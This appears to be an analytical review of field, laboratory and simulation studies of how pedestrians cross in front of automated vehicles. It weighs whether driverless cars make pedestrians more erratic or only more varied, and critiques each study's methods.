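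### Pedestrians who never look

Chen and colleagues ran their fourth experiment on the main road of a Canadian university campus, using a car with dark window tint to hide the driver. They filmed 52 pedestrians crossing in front of the car without signal lights and 114 with them. In both groups, 27% looked directly at the car.

Of the 45 people who looked, 21 then changed their behavior. Seven hesitated, five let the car go first, five jogged across, and four stopped after crossing to take photographs. Leaving out the photographers, 17 of the 166 pedestrians, about one in ten, reacted in a way the car might not have predicted. The researchers saw no clear difference between the groups with and without lights.

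Most people didn't look, because somebody else was already on the crossing. Chen and colleagues describe an unspoken rule that the first and last people to cross watch the traffic while those in between follow. A group like this may be easier to predict than one person alone, since the followers copy the leader. But if the leader turns back, people who haven't been watching the car are left in the road.

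There is no figure for an ordinary car on the same road to compare with the 10%. The researchers also put signs about the study along the road and on the car, which may have made some pedestrians curious or careful. Pedestrians could not see through the car's tinted windows, so some may have thought it was an ordinary car with dark glass.

### Shuttles on a London path

Hulse (2022), in *Pedestrians' perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing interactions*, studied a 2018 trial of real automated vehicles in Greenwich, London. Four small shuttle pods marked "driverless" ran along a riverside path previously used only by pedestrians and cyclists. They travelled at about 9 miles an hour, with a steward on board who could take over. Before the trial, Hulse surveyed 267 people who lived or worked in the borough, and they rated the risk to pedestrians as about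 the same from automated vehicles as from human-driven ones. During the trial, observers recorded 66 people crossing a pod's path and 264 people passing a pod or being overtaken by one.

Among the 66 who crossed, 89% did not wait for the pod to go by. Hulse compared them with pedestrians in earlier studies of human-driven vehicles, at crossing points without markings or signals:

| | Greenwich pods | Earlier studies of human-driven vehicles |
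|---|---|---|
| Did not wait for the vehicle to pass | 89% | 60–65% |
| Hesitated after stepping out | 15% | 41% stopped, 11% stepped back |
| Changed speed while crossing | 29% | 21–32% |

By these figures, people were bolder in front of the pods and hesitated less. But the comparison is loose, because the earlier figures come from ordinary roads, some of them in China, and a small pod moving at 9 miles an hour on a riverside path is less frightening than a car. The 15% is also only ten people.

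Hulse found that people stepped out confidently and then adjusted their speed as the pod came nearer. She describes this as an initial boldness that diminished, but she means within a crossing, and she did not compare the first week of the trial with the fifth. She also reports that 74% accepted a gap of 10 metres or less, about 2.4 seconds at the pod's speed, which she classes as unsafe. That figure overstates the risk people took, because it includes those who walked behind the pod and so had no reason to want it far away. The share was 96% among them and 53% among those who walked in front.

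Of those who crossed, 41% entered the crossing area while the pod was approaching and then turned to walk behind it. Until they turned, they would have looked much like people about to walk in front. This poses a particular problem for a car, because if it braked for them, it would stop where they meant to walk and they would have to change their plan.

People who met a pod along the path behaved far more uniformly. When it came towards them, 95% moved aside, and when it came from behind, 73% did. Most moved towards the open side of the path, which few had favoured when no pods were running, so Hulse suggests that they were uncomfortable and wanted distance. Pedestrians gave way much less often in earlier British studies of spaces shared with ordinary vehicles. A pod's software could therefore have predicted what most people on this path would do, at least while pods were new there.

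Two smaller field studies looked at how people try to communicate. *I, AV* (Large, Hallewell and colleagues, 2023) reports that some pedestrians in Nottingham gestured to a car with no visible driver, apparently to show that they meant to cross or to thank it. In a two-day Swiss study, described in swiss.tech's *How people on foot react to automated vehicles*, older pedestrians looked for eye contact with someone in charge and were more afraid, while younger ones were more confident or barely impressed. If that holds elsewhere, driverless cars would make pedestrians differ more from each other without making any individual erratic.

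### The same approach with and without a driver

Rodríguez Palmeiro, Van der Kint and colleagues (2018), in *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles*, came closest to the comparison that the question needs. On a closed road at Delft University of Technology, 24 students watched a white Toyota approach and took a step back at the last moment when they would still have crossed. In four of the five versions, the passenger secretly drove with a joystick, so the car moved in much the same way each time. Only the behaviour of the man in the driver's seat and the signs on the car changed:

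| Joystick-driven car | Average smallest acceptable gap (car from left / right) | Standard deviation (left / right) |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive "driver", no signs | 7.37 s / 7.40 s | 1.46 s / 1.44 s |
| "Driver" reading a newspaper | 7.55 s / 6.97 s | 1.46 s / 1.46 s |
| "Self-driving" on bonnet and door, inattentive "driver" | 7.53 s / 7.67 s | 1.80 s / 1.78 s |
| "Self-driving" on roof, inattentive "driver" | 7.22 s / 7.06 s | 1.45 s / 1.27 s |

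The averages did not differ significantly, and neither did participants' ratings of how stressed they felt. People differed more from each other (the standard deviations were larger) with the signs on the bonnet and door, but not with the roof sign, which participants found clearer. With 24 people, a difference in spread of this size could easily be chance. In the fifth version, the man in the driver's seat drove by hand. People accepted gaps of about 5.6 seconds, but the car also came faster, so that result can't be compared with the others.

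However, 19 of the 20 participants who noticed the newspaper said it had affected their decision. Six said they stepped back earlier because of it, and one said he let the car come closer because he assumed a self-driving car would always yield. Opposite reactions like these would leave the average unchanged but should increase the spread, and the spread stayed the same with the newspaper.

The experiment has two limitations. Only nine of the 20 participants who gave an audible answer thought the car had ever driven itself. The university's ethics committee also did not allow anyone to enter the road, so the researchers could not observe people stopping or turning back partway across.

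In their study of automated trucks, Ye and colleagues measured how much the gaps people accepted varied across a much larger group. Participants watched nine trucks pass at 20 kilometres an hour, with gaps that grew from 2 seconds to 9, and pressed a button when they would have crossed. They accepted a gap of 5.35 seconds on average, after watching about five gaps. About 10% accepted 3 seconds or less, and fewer than 1% accepted 2 seconds. If the researchers timed the gaps from the front of one truck to the front of the next, as is usual, the 9.5-metre truck takes up 1.7 seconds of each, which leaves about 3.6 seconds of empty road in the average accepted gap.

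People who said they often broke traffic rules accepted shorter gaps, and people who described themselves as considerate waited for longer ones. So some of the variation reflects lasting habits, which people presumably also have around human drivers. Each participant chose only once, so the study can't show whether individuals choose consistently. All the trucks were automated, so it also can't show whether the missing driver made a difference.

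### Stepping out to test the car

In Greenwich, two people deliberately interfered with a pod. One man stayed in front of it, forcing it to crawl behind him, then swore at it and let it pass. Another pressed his face to the door window, which made it stop. Some of the people Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed had also stepped out to make a car stop.

Game theory explains why a car that always stops encourages pedestrians to step out. Suppose a pedestrian loses 1 second by waiting, and a collision would be as bad for her as losing *C* seconds. If the car keeps going with probability *p*, she loses the equivalent of *p* × *C* seconds on average by stepping out, so she gains by stepping out whenever *p* is less than 1 / *C*. If *C* is 100, she should wait for a car that fails to yield just over 1% of the time. If the car always yields, *p* is zero, so she should never wait, however much she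 fears a collision.

Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, built a car that does not always yield. Every half-second it predicted whether it and the pedestrian would collide. If so, it chose full or half speed partly at random, and was more likely to yield as the two got closer. Twenty-seven volunteers each crossed its path 20 times. For safety, the car moved at 0.2 metres a second, and participants had to place one foot on each floor tile, which slowed them to about a quarter or a third of their normal speed. A passenger could cut the power at any time.

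The pedestrians went first in 57% of the conflicts, but the experimenter kept moving the car's starting point to make the contests close, so the figure is a poor guide to how often pedestrians go first on a real street. The more useful result is that, across the group, the chance that a pedestrian had given way rose smoothly from about zero at 4 metres from the meeting point to almost one at the end, although nobody could have predicted when a particular person would yield.

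The curve fitted best when pedestrians were assumed to treat a collision as no worse than losing 3 seconds. Soni and Fox suggest that people were avoiding being crowded by the car, as well as being hit by it. The pedestrians also had little to fear at that speed. The passenger had to make three emergency stops in 540 crossings. Each time, the participant admitted to testing the passenger's reactions and said they would have been less aggressive without a passenger there to stop the car.

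The strategy deters people from exploiting the car by making it slightly unpredictable, but newcomers trying to learn what driverless cars do can't learn to predict a random choice. This is harmless at 0.2 metres a second. At 30 miles an hour, a car that sometimes didn't slow down would frighten cautious people as well as those it was meant to deter.

### Predicting each step

Al-Haideri and Farooq (2026), in *Modelling Pedestrian Behaviour in Autonomous Vehicle Encounters Using Naturalistic Dataset*, trained a model to predict whether a pedestrian was speeding up or slowing down in each second of a crossing. They used recordings from the public driving dataset nuScenes of 137 adults crossing in front of a sensor-equipped car in Boston or Singapore, and divided the crossings into 1,875 one-second steps.

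The model was right about 325 of the 563 steps in a test set, or 58%. Guessing at random between the two possible answers would have got about 282 right, and answering "slowing down" every time would have got 293, so the model had learned only a little.

The researchers' definitions of slowing down and speeding up partly explain this. They compared the distance a person covered in one second with the distance she would have covered at her current speed. Anything below 99% counted as slowing down and anything above it as speeding up, which divided the steps almost exactly in half. Someone walking at 1.30 metres a second who covers 1.28 metres in the next second is slowing down by this rule, while someone who covers 1.29 metres is speeding up, although she has slowed slightly. People who walk steadily fall on one side or the other more or less by chance, and no model could predict which. Al-Haideri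 and Farooq acknowledge that many steps lay close to the boundary, and that they had no data on where people were looking. The 58% is therefore poor evidence that pedestrians are unpredictable.

The model's clearest finding concerns direction. It scored the threat from the car as:

threat = cos(angle between the walking direction and the car) / (1 + seconds to collision)

A car straight ahead scores 0.5 when it is one second from collision and 0.25 when it is three seconds away. People tended to speed up when the threat was ahead of them and slow down when it was behind. The researchers suggest that people may judge the two kinds of threat differently. A simpler explanation is that people may hurry until they are out of the car's way and then relax. When someone walks straight across a road, an approaching car is slightly ahead of her until she reaches its path and slightly behind her once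 she has passed it.

The study may not be about automated driving. Al-Haideri and Farooq call the recording cars AVs but don't report whether software or a person was driving them, and companies often have people drive sensor-equipped cars to collect data. If people drove these cars, the results describe how pedestrians react to human drivers. Either way, the study includes no ordinary cars for comparison.

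Wang and colleagues built a simulated pedestrian that learned to cross by trial and error. It sees only the two nearest vehicles in each lane, judges their distance imprecisely, reconsiders every 0.3 seconds and takes about a third of a second to act. It earns points for reaching the other side and loses them for collisions, near misses, running and wasted time. It paused before most crossings without being programmed to. It also aborted some crossings and made others in stages, stopping partway to wait for a gap in the next lane. It did all three more often in denser traffic, as real people had in earlier studies.

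The simulated pedestrian perceives only movement, so it cannot distinguish a car with a driver from one without. It hesitates because of uncertainty about traffic and the risk of being hit. A person's hesitation in front of an AV is therefore no evidence that the missing driver caused it. The model is still a crude substitute for a person. Vehicles hit the simulated pedestrian in 7.5% of crossings, far more often than they hit real pedestrians, and for most of its behaviour, Wang and colleagues checked only whether the general direction matched human data.

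### How hesitation and waiting feed each other

A pedestrian who is unsure of the car may hesitate. This makes it harder for the software to predict whether she will cross, so the car may wait, creep forward or set off. Any of these can make her less sure, and she hesitates again. Brown and colleagues describe similar stand-offs between self-driving cars and other cars. Researchers have measured some steps of this loop much better than others:

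| Step | What researchers have found |
|---|---|
| Doubt about the car makes her hesitate | A short delay in the Leeds headset experiment, but the comparison was weak |
| Hesitation makes her harder to predict | Plausible but unmeasured: Al-Haideri and Farooq did not report errors separately for people who hesitated |
| Uncertain software makes the car wait, creep or drive on | Outsiders have filmed long, unexplained stops, but could not see what the software predicted |
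| Odd movement by the car makes her hesitate again | Observed at Stanford when the car restarted |

A simple model shows why two cautious parties can get stuck. Suppose the car and the pedestrian are both standing still, and in each round each of them either waits or goes. If one goes and the other waits, they have settled the matter. If both wait, or both start and stop again, they need another round. These figures are invented:

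| Chance that the car waits | Chance that the pedestrian waits | Average number of rounds | Chance in each round that both go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 2 | 25% |
| 90% | 90% | 5.6 | 1% |
| 100% | 90% | 10 | 0% |
| 100% | 50% | 2 | 0% |

The stand-off lasts longest when the car always waits and the pedestrian doesn't trust it to. A more assertive car would shorten the stand-off, but would sometimes set off at the same moment as the pedestrian. The last row is as quick as the first and avoids this risk, because the car always waits and the pedestrian is more willing to go. A car can encourage this by stopping completely and well back, and by showing that it will stay put. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues trained their simulated pedestrian further among slower, sparser vehicles that yielded more, it hesitated and turned back less, and walked across more smoothly.

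A car that always stops for pedestrians becomes easier to exploit. An operator has to accept some exploitation, because discouraging the few people who step out for fun would also make cautious newcomers less sure of the car.

### More erratic, or only more varied?

None of these studies shows that people cross more erratically in front of an AV than in front of a human driver who moves the car in the same way. In the field, most people crossed normally in front of a car that looked driverless, and those who hesitated at Stanford were reacting to a car that restarted in front of them. At Delft, where the car moved the same way in each condition, the average gap did not change when the "driver" was inattentive. The spread did not detectably change either, though a study of 24 people could have missed a difference. If AVs do make people cross more erratically, the most likely cause is the way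 the cars move, such as long unexplained stops and false starts.

There is better evidence that people differ more from each other, but it comes mainly from what they say. In the British Columbia ratings, the effect of calling a car self-driving varied between people with a standard deviation of about 2 seconds, after a rough correction for noise. If all of that variation had appeared at the kerb in Delft, the spread in acceptable gaps would have grown from about 1.5 seconds to 2.5. The measured spreads were between 1.3 and 1.8 seconds. Disbelief among the students probably explains some of the shortfall, but people's opinions also seem likely to vary more than their crossing does.

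An assessor should therefore report more than the average, with separate results for the boldest and most hesitant tenths of newcomers, since a car has to cope with both. Each person should judge the same approach at least five times, with and without a visible driver, so that the assessor can tell differences between people from inconsistency in one person's judgments. A city with robotaxis could check the result by filming one crossing with a fixed camera on a day when both human-driven and driverless cars pass. It would have to compare approaches with similar speeds and stopping distances, since differences in how pedestrians cross could otherwise come from how the cars drive.
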